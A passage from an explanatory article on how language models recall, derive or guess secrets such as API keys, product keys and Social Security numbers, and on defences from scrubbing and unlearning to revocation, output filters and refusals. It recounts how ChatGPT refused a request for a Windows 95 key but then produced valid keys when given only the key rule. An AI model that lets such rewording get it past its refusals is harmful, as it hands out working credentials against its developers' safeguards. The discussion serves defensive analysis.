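None of these methods stops a model from copying a string from the prompt or a web page. They don't stop guessing either, so a model may still give several people the same made-up password.

### Finding the secrets

A program has to recognize a secret before it can remove it. The simplest programs search for known formats, such as the fixed opening letters of many access tokens. Check digits also help, because a program that recalculates them can ignore nine in ten random numbers of the right length.

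Such searches can fail when a string departs even slightly from the expected format, as Biringa and Kul (2025) point out in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*. Many passwords have no format at all. Other detectors learn from examples what secrets look like, but tend to raise many false alarms. Biringa and Kul used GPT-2 to convert each string into numbers for a classifier to sort, and improved on the best earlier tool by 13 per cent on a public benchmark.

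The detector was designed to check code before a developer publishes it, and training data is far larger than that code. If a detector raised one false alarm per million tokens, it would raise 4.6 million across OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens, and each would remove some harmless text.

Names and other personal details are harder to find because a program has to identify them from context. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites software that found 97 per cent of the names in clinical records but only 80 per cent of the care unit numbers.

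Small miss rates add up when a secret has many copies. If a program catches each copy 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of ten copies will survive. In practice the misses are not independent, since a program that misses a secret because of its unusual spacing will miss every copy with that spacing.

Lukas and colleagues also measured how well scrubbing works. They trained versions of GPT-2 further on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They then had each version write about 4 million tokens and searched the output for names from the training text, leaving out names that the original GPT-2 also produced. These are the results for a version with 774 million parameters that they trained on the court cases:

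| | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the names that the model revealed | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Correct name picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% |
| Perplexity (error in predicting new text) | 9 | 14 | 16 |

After scrubbing, attempts to pick the right name from 100 candidates did no better than chance. But the count of zero leaks is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used automatic taggers both to mask names and to count leaks. A name that the taggers missed could have leaked without being counted.

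Scrubbing also made the model worse at predicting new court cases, though less than the table suggests. Part of the difference arises because a scrubbed model writes a mask where a name belongs. When the researchers also masked the names in the unprotected model's output, its perplexity rose from 9 to 14.

### Deleting repeated text

A deduplication program only has to recognize repeated text, not secrets. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models wrote a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy, rather than the ten times as often expected if the rate were proportional to the number of copies.

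*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the model trained on deduplicated text reproduced about 20 times less of its training data. The paper also reports that deduplication does not make models worse at predicting text and sometimes makes them better, so developers have little reason not to do it.

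Deleting repeated text probably protects short secrets less than long passages. Kandpal and colleagues measured the effect on passages of 400 characters, and many keys are much shorter than the 50-token repeats that get deleted. If a thousand programmers paste the same key into different programs, the code around it differs, so there may be no 50-token repeat to delete, and all thousand copies would then stay in the training data. Deleting shorter repeats could catch these keys, but it would also remove many ordinary phrases.

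Deduplication also leaves one copy, which can be enough for a model to leak the data. Lukas and colleagues found that unprotected models sometimes revealed a name that had occurred only once. In their tests, leakage rose only in proportion to the number of copies, perhaps because they trained existing models further instead of starting from scratch.

### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record, such as a document or an email, can affect the result of training. In practice, the training program caps each record's effect on the weights and adds random noise. The definition is:

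P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in one record, M is the training procedure, and O is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Lukas and colleagues set ε to 8 and δ to one divided by the number of records.

The differential privacy formula compares training with and without a record, much as the test for recall compares training with and without the copies of a string. Suppose a record contains a club member's nine-digit number. A model that has learned the check-digit rule but was never trained on the record has a one in 100 million chance of writing that number. With an ε of 8, training on the record can multiply this chance by at most e⁸, or about 3,000. The chance is then at most about one in 34,000, plus δ. This is the worst case, and a real model may leak much less.

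The protection weakens quickly if several records contain the same secret. For ten records, the ε in the formula becomes 80, and e⁸⁰ is so large that the limit offers no useful protection. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a home address shared in emails among a group of people. In their tests, the models trained with differential privacy never revealed a name that occurred only once.

A model trained on the company emails with differential privacy produced no real phone numbers, but it did produce real email addresses, which typically resembled their owners' names. A model can guess such an address from the name, so limiting what it learns from the record containing the address does little to prevent this.

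Limiting each training record's influence on the model does not prevent derivation either, because the model is just as likely to produce a derived string without copies of it in the training data. The rule usually appears in many records, so the model can learn it even if each one contributes only a little.

### When deleting one address exposes another

Deleting some people's data can make other people's data easier to extract. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into encyclopedia text, each only once, and trained a version of GPT-2 further on that text. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts and recorded which inserted addresses it wrote. They then deleted those addresses from the data and repeated the training from the same starting point.

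The retrained model no longer produced the addresses that the researchers had deleted, but the same prompts now produced addresses that the first model had not written. The researchers deleted those too, and needed four rounds before no new ones appeared. Chance differences between training runs don't explain the result, because models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer addresses.

The newly exposed addresses were already easy for the first model to predict. The researchers used greedy decoding, which gives only one answer to each prompt, so the second most likely address could probably appear once the most likely one was removed.

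Expanding the training data from a tenth of the addresses to all of them also made the model reveal more than seven times as many addresses from that original tenth.

Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which a model did not write an email address soon after training on it but did so later, after training on other text. Similar names seem to be part of the cause, because when the researchers removed the later text that contained matching names, all but 10 of these addresses stopped appearing. Random keys have much less in common with one another, so deleting one should be less likely to expose others, but the researchers tested only email addresses.

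### Why deleting strings does not stop derivation

Deletion can still prevent a great deal of recall. The argument that it cannot prevent derivation has three premises:

1. Removing data deletes particular strings from the training text.
2. To derive a string, a model needs only the rule and the ability to apply it.
3. Deleting the strings leaves both the rule and the ability in place.

If all three are true, a model that could derive a string before the deletion can still do so afterwards.

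A model can derive a string it has never seen, so deleting the string from the training data doesn't prevent this if the rule remains. The rule usually does remain. If the club has a member's number deleted, every explanation of the check-digit formula is still in the data, and a model that applies the formula will produce issued numbers as often as before. The same would be true if the club had all 20 million issued numbers deleted.

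A formula that nobody ever wrote down is an exception. The numbers themselves may be the only evidence of it, in which case deleting all of them would also delete the rule. Deleting a few would not, since a model could learn the same pattern from the rest.

The argument also fails if the developer deletes more than strings. To prevent derivation, a developer could try to remove the rule too.

### Deleting the rule as well

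The best evidence that removing data can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep a whole subject out of the training data, namely biology that might help somebody make a weapon. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage.

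The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they could not compare possible answers. Filtering did not hurt their performance on other subjects. The researchers then trained them on the missing material for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the models still knew little of it. Protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

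O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. The rule for an obscure product key is precise and may appear on only a few pages, so a filter might well remove it. The formula for book numbers is far more widespread, and it uses ordinary multiplication and addition, which no developer would remove from a model to stop it from computing check digits.

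*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the limits of removing data with a toy example. Suppose a tiger is a big, striped cat and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can delete the concept of a tiger, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras. If a user then defines a tiger in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again.

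Enderman gave ChatGPT the rule for Windows 95 keys, so deleting the rule from its training data would have made no difference. Shumailov and colleagues use examples to argue that a model can still use removed information if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this and found that models trained on filtered data did well on the forbidden subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An agent that can search the web could fetch such a passage itself, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find it without the model.

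A model may be able to infer a rule from examples even if nobody supplies it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five hidden ones, each labelled only with a number. No document named a hidden city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. When asked afterwards which city a number stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average.

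Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on examples of 19 arithmetic functions, such as adding 14 or finding the remainder after division by 2. Each example gave one input and its output. The models could write most of the simple functions as code, but often failed on functions that combined multiplication with addition. A check-digit formula combines many digits and is more complicated than any of these.

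The researchers had prepared thousands of examples of each function, whereas examples in ordinary training data are scattered among unrelated documents. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and current models are much stronger.

Deleting a rule from the training data is most useful when few documents contain it, few examples of it remain, and the model cannot search the web. Deletion stops only users who don't know the rule themselves. Someone who already knows how to compute a product key can do it with a short program and hardly needs a language model.

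### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model whose weights it intended to publish (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these cuts.

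The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model still solved 81 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K3, so the cuts took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

Perhaps hacking depends mostly on general programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to understand what a program does and how it can go wrong, and it also learns this from ordinary code and bug reports. In that case, the model worked out many attacks without having seen similar ones, as we would expect from the argument about derivation.

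Moonshot may also have filtered the training data too late. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. If Moonshot filtered only the data for this later training, the model could still use what it had learned about attacks in the main stage of training. The filter could also have missed some of the material it was supposed to remove.

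K3's score may be a poor baseline, too. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work by training on the answers of its Claude models, and The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned largely from those answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so the answers would contain few examples of attacks. K3 might then have been unusually weak at hacking for its general ability, and later training could have improved it greatly with fairly little difficulty. NIST reports that K3 was also well behind the leading models when British and American government institutes tested its ability to develop exploits, so its weakness was not limited to Moonshot's test.

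These explanations are compatible, and we cannot separate them using Moonshot's three scores. To do that, Moonshot would have to filter all the training data from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and run the test again. The comparison would still be imperfect, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested factual knowledge, while Moonshot tested a skill.

### How to judge unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, but developers often learn of a leaked key or receive a deletion request after the model is in use. The surest way to remove the data's influence is to delete it and train the model again, which is very expensive. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead.

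Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two aims of unlearning. For privacy, unlearning succeeds if the changed model behaves like one trained without the deleted data. For content regulation, the developer wants the model to stop producing certain content, regardless of what data it learned from.

Unlearning can therefore succeed by the privacy standard even if the model still gives a correct answer. Suppose the club's developer makes a model unlearn one member's number, and a tester then asks for any membership number and gets one that belongs to a real member. A model that had never seen an issued number would do the same one time in five. Liu and colleagues found that models retrained after researchers deleted longer passages can even repeat those passages, because similar text remains in the data.

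To check whether unlearning worked, a tester should measure how likely the model is to write the particular number it was supposed to forget. If the probability has fallen from 50 per cent to about one in 100 million, unlearning has worked. If the model still gives the number a much higher probability than similar numbers it never saw, some memory remains. The test is simpler for a random access token, because any appearance of the token means unlearning failed or the model copied it from somewhere.

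Unlearning every leaked Windows 95 key could fully meet the privacy standard without stopping a model from producing working keys. A model that has learned the rule and can divide would still compute new ones.

A model that no longer writes a secret may still retain it. O'Brien and colleagues found that *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, worked well at first but quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Models trained on filtered data still lacked that knowledge. Borkar and colleagues found that a model that had stopped writing some email addresses wrote them again after training on text that shared fragments with them.

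### The right to erasure

European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A company can delete someone's phone number from its training data. Whether the person can also demand a change to the trained model depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data.

Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relationships between them into weights. The data protection authority of Hamburg argued in a 2024 discussion paper that these weights do not store information about identifiable people. On this view, people could still exercise their data protection rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

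In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024. It held that regulators cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in its training data, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. If a company developed a model unlawfully, an authority may order it to delete training data or even the model.

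The Board's test is more useful than the distinction between a model and a database because it depends on what people can get out of the model, not on how the weights represent the data. The Hamburg authority is right that a model is not a database with a row for each person, and Borkar and colleagues also write that a model can sometimes generate its training data, not that it "contains" a copy. But the tests with planted numbers show that somebody may still be able to recover a whole number from the model's probabilities, so the distinction offers little protection to the person concerned.

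The Board's test concerns people whose data was used for training, so it fits recall much better than derivation or guessing. If Gemini made up Fernando's number, a right to erasure would do little for him. He might have a better claim under the requirement that personal data be accurate, because Gemini presents his number as that of a clinic or a pharmacy. Google could meet that claim by preventing Gemini from giving out the number, wherever it came from.

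## Protections that do not depend on the training data

An AI company can control only what its own models write. The organisations that issue numbers, keys and passwords can do more, because a string works only while some validator accepts it. By changing what the validator accepts, they can stop a string from working whether a model recalled, derived or guessed it.

### How Social Security numbers became predictable

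The US began assigning nine-digit Social Security numbers in 1936 to track workers' earnings and pay their benefits. Banks and other organisations later used the same numbers to identify their customers. Many then treated knowing a number as evidence that an applicant was the person it belonged to.

US Social Security numbers were badly suited to being used as secrets, because the Social Security Administration assigned them in a regular order that depended on where and when people applied. From the late 1980s, more and more parents applied for a number when they registered a birth, under a programme meant to reduce fraud. A person's date and state of birth therefore became a good clue to their number.

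Acquisti and Gross (2009), in *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, tested the accuracy of their predictions on more than half a million people who had died and whose numbers were public.

| | First five digits, one attempt | Whole number, 100 attempts | Whole number, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1973–1988 | 7% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Born 1989–2003 | 44% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| Random nine-digit guesses | 0.001% | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |

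For the younger group, 1,000 predictions were about 85,000 times as likely to include the right number as 1,000 random guesses. People born in small states were the most exposed. The first five digits were right for 90 per cent of people born in Vermont in 1995, but for only 2 per cent of those born in California in 1980. In some states the entropy of a number fell from about 30 bits to 11, which leaves about 2,000 possibilities.

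The method also worked on living people. Acquisti and Gross took the birth details of 621 students from their public social network profiles and correctly predicted the first five digits of the Social Security number for 6.3 per cent. Most of the students came from populous states and were born before the change in the late 1980s, so a low rate was to be expected.

The study did not involve a language model, but it shows why removing a person's data may not protect them. The pattern came from other people's numbers, so deleting every copy of one student's number from the web would not have changed the prediction.

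A thief who can try millions of people doesn't need a foolproof way to predict a Social Security number. Acquisti and Gross estimated that 1,000 attempts per person would be enough to find the complete numbers of almost 5 million living people born between 1989 and 2003, if their birth details were available. Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data* reports that a Social Security Administration spokesman called the claim that Acquisti had cracked a code a "dramatic exaggeration" and correctly said there was no foolproof way to predict a number.

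### Random assignment and the numbers it left exposed

The Social Security Administration began assigning Social Security numbers at random on 25 June 2011. Its spokesman had said the plan was unrelated to Acquisti and Gross's study, and the agency had announced it in 2007, although Acquisti and Gross describe the 2007 proposal as covering only the first three digits. *Consequences of Social Security Number Randomization* (Kestenbaum, 2012), written by an agency employee, gives fear of identity theft as the main reason for the change and cites the study as an example. Some people had also argued that the numbers were running out, but the agency's actuaries calculated that the old method could have lasted another 50 years.

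The agency had about 423 million unused numbers to draw from. Someone making a thousand guesses at a newly assigned number therefore had about one chance in 423,000 of getting it right, even if they knew the person's date and place of birth.

Random assignment did not protect the 466 million numbers that the Social Security Administration had already issued. The agency's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* explains that holders kept their existing numbers. The agency replaces a number only in special cases, such as when identity theft continues to harm the holder. Most Americans born before the switch therefore still have a number from the predictable series. Some legislators wanted to hide the first five digits in public documents, but those are the easiest to predict.

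A made-up number is also just as likely to belong to somebody as it was before the switch. At that time, the agency had issued 52 per cent of the 889 million usable numbers. A language model that picked a usable number at random would produce an issued one more than half the time, though it would have almost no chance of producing a particular person's.

The change had drawbacks too. Banks and employers could no longer reject false numbers for not fitting the order of assignment. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) explains that this makes it harder to detect people who build a false identity around a number that nobody holds. The change also hindered research on twins, who often used to get consecutive numbers. Kestenbaum estimated that the agency's method for finding them would now miss about a sixth of the pairs it had been identifying.

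### Checking the register

A bank can ask the Social Security Administration whether a Social Security number matches a name and date of birth. The agency's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* returns yes or no and indicates which detail is wrong. An invented number will almost always fail because it would have to belong to someone with that name and date of birth.

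Only financial institutions and companies working for them can use the service, and they need the number holder's written consent. Annual fees range from $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks to about $5.9 million for up to 200 million, which at full use is 51 cents a check at the lowest tier and about 3 cents at the highest.

A match shows that the details belong together, but the person presenting them may have stolen them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) therefore also require a check that the applicant is the rightful owner, for example by comparing the applicant's face with the photo on an identity document. Two civil liberties groups, EPIC and ACLU (2023), had urged NIST to stop accepting the Social Security number as a way to verify identity. The final guidelines still list it as an example of a government identifier, which is reasonable if it serves only to distinguish people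 with the same name.

In *Social Security Numbers are Not Random*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2009) was unimpressed by the predictions, objecting that the numbers were never secret and that a thief who wanted a million of them would break into a database. He was probably right about the thief, but his objection strengthens the case against using the numbers as proof of identity. An identifier should not serve as proof if it follows a guessable rule or if, though random, it is on file with every employer and bank.

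Software makers can also check product keys against a register of the keys they have issued. When a customer enters a key, the program contacts an activation server, which looks the key up and can count how many computers have used it. This stops invented keys and limits the damage from a leaked one. But the maker has to keep the server running for as long as people use the program, and an honest customer without an internet connection may be unable to activate it.

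### Signatures and random tokens

A digital signature lets a program reject invented keys without contacting a server, because only the holder of the private key can sign a licence. AWS's *Cryptographic Signing of Licenses* describes a licensing system in which the private key never leaves Amazon's key management service.

Signatures are long, which was a serious drawback when customers had to type their keys. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, each character holds 5 bits, so a 2,048-bit RSA signature takes 410 characters. CodeGuru's *Product Keys Based on Elliptic Curve Cryptography* favours elliptic curves partly because they give shorter keys. A common type of elliptic-curve signature has 512 bits and still takes 103 characters, but the length hardly matters if the customer downloads the licence as a file.

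A user can also alter the program so that it skips the check, as *Using encryption to verify a license key* points out.

Neither signatures nor long random tokens help once somebody has published the string, because a model can then recall or copy it.

### Limits on attempts

Shorter secrets need a limit on wrong guesses. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* generally requires a service to disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. This limit gives someone guessing a fixed six-digit code at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. For codes sent to a phone, NIST requires such a limit only if they have fewer than 64 bits, because longer codes have too many possible values for guessing to work.

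A limit of 100 attempts instead of 1,000 would have cut the success rate for guessing the younger group's Social Security numbers from 8.5 to 0.9 per cent. But each bank counts only its own failed attempts, and Acquisti and Gross noted that no central system recorded failures as they happened.

No practical limit on guesses will protect a password that is predictable enough. An attacker who suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated a password could start with the one that model produces most often. NIST requires services to reject new passwords that appear on a list of common, expected or compromised ones, and a service could add the passwords that models produce most often. The list doesn't have to be enormous, since it only needs to cover the passwords an attacker would try before reaching the limit.

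Limits on attempts can lock out the rightful owner, and an attacker can cause this on purpose by entering wrong passwords. The limits also work only if the guesser doesn't control the validator. A program on the user's own computer cannot reliably enforce a limit, because the user can reinstall it and start again.

### Expiry and revocation

A model does no harm by repeating a memorized credential that no longer works. Under NIST's rules, a login code sent to a phone works only once and for no more than 10 minutes. Training a model takes far longer than that, so any such code in the training data will have expired before the model can repeat it.

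Access tokens can expire too, though over weeks or months, and a program that uses one will stop working if its owner forgets to renew the token. NIST forbids services from requiring routine password changes, which tend to make people choose weaker passwords, but it requires a change when there is evidence that someone else has the password.

Services often learn of a leaked token from GitHub. When GitHub finds a string in public code that matches the format used by one of its partners, it sends the partner the string and its location, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*. The partner looks up the string in its own records. It then decides whether to revoke the secret, issue a new one or contact the owner, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*. GitHub advises partners to treat every secret it reports as compromised.

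Hundreds of services take part. In November 2025, GitHub (2025) extended the reports to unlisted gists, which are code snippets that anyone with the address can open, though many users believe they are private.

Immediate revocation can break a working application, but leaving the decision to the owner is risky. Demir and colleagues found that many owners do not act even after a warning. The arrangement also covers only secrets with a recognisable format and an issuer. If a developer or a model makes up a database password, GitHub has no company to notify.

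An AI company could use the same arrangement for keys that its models write, without having to retrain them.

### Filters on the model's output

AI companies can also check a model's answer before the user sees it. NVIDIA offers a tool for chatbots that compares each response with known key formats. Similar software from Bifrost includes 222 rules for matching these formats.

These filters work whether the model recalled, derived or guessed the key, but they cannot distinguish a live key from a harmless example with the same format. OxideShield's documentation shows its filter blocking an Amazon key that is plainly labelled as an example. Bifrost lets customers list known false alarms, but nobody can list every invented key in advance.

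Most of the strings a credential filter blocks may be harmless. A filter that blocked every well-formed credential GitHub Copilot suggested in the 2023 study would have stopped about 12 apparently invented strings for every one that appeared in public code. Such blocks matter little in a conversation, but they are more annoying for a programmer whose tutorial or test file needs a dummy key.

Strings without a distinctive format are harder to filter. About 89 per cent of all nine-digit numbers are well-formed Social Security numbers, so a filter that checked only the digits would block most nine-digit order numbers and account balances.

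Some filters look for strings that seem random. ByteChef, an automation company, lets its customers choose how strict the test is and warns that the strictest setting raises more false alarms. The default setting requires at least 3.8 bits of entropy per character and a mixture of character types. A 16-character password with no repeated characters scores 4 bits per character, so the filter would count the password Claude produces most often as random. The filter would be right to block it, but its score has the same flaw as the password-strength calculators.

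A developer who knows which string to block can avoid most of these mistakes. Google could check Gemini's answers against a list containing Fernando's number without blocking other Spanish numbers. But somebody has to report each number first, and the list contains personal data that the company must protect.

### Refusals

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, or have a second model screen requests first. A guide from UC San Diego gives a sample policy under which the screening model flags any request for credentials or secret keys.

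Refusal works best when the user says what the string is for. A model can recognise the purpose of a request that names a product and asks for a key, but a request that only gives a rule for arranging letters and digits may look the same as one from a programmer who needs test data or a teacher preparing an exercise. This is why ChatGPT refused Enderman's request for a Windows 95 key but then wrote strings that followed the rule when the request gave only the rule.

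A developer could train the model to recognise the rules of particular products, but somebody would have to collect those rules, and some of them have innocent uses. Programmers, for example, routinely use the Luhn formula to make up card numbers to test checkout pages. Refusing every request to apply a numerical rule would make a model much less useful and do little to stop people who already know the rule.

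Refusals are more valuable when the user lacks the information. If someone asks for a private person's home phone number, the model can decline without working out whether it remembers the number or would be guessing.

### Software that nobody can update

Most of these measures require a change to the validator, and nobody can change the copies of Windows 95 already on disc. The documentation of the fman build system, a tool for packaging desktop programs, warns developers that once someone publishes a key generator for their software, their licensing method is "compromised beyond repair". Developers can release a new version with a different check, but the old version will still accept the old keys.

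A generated Windows 95 key can do very little harm. Microsoft stopped supporting the operating system in 2001, and working keys were public long before ChatGPT existed. A key lets someone who has a copy of the obsolete system activate it without paying, but it doesn't open anyone's account or reveal personal data. A small company that still sells a program with this kind of check could lose real income, but it can use signed keys in the next version, even if its customers work offline.

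Old Social Security numbers are just as hard to replace, and the possible harm is much greater, since a thief can borrow money in the holder's name. But if a bank stops treating knowledge of the number as proof of identity, a customer with a predictable number is safer there without needing a new one.
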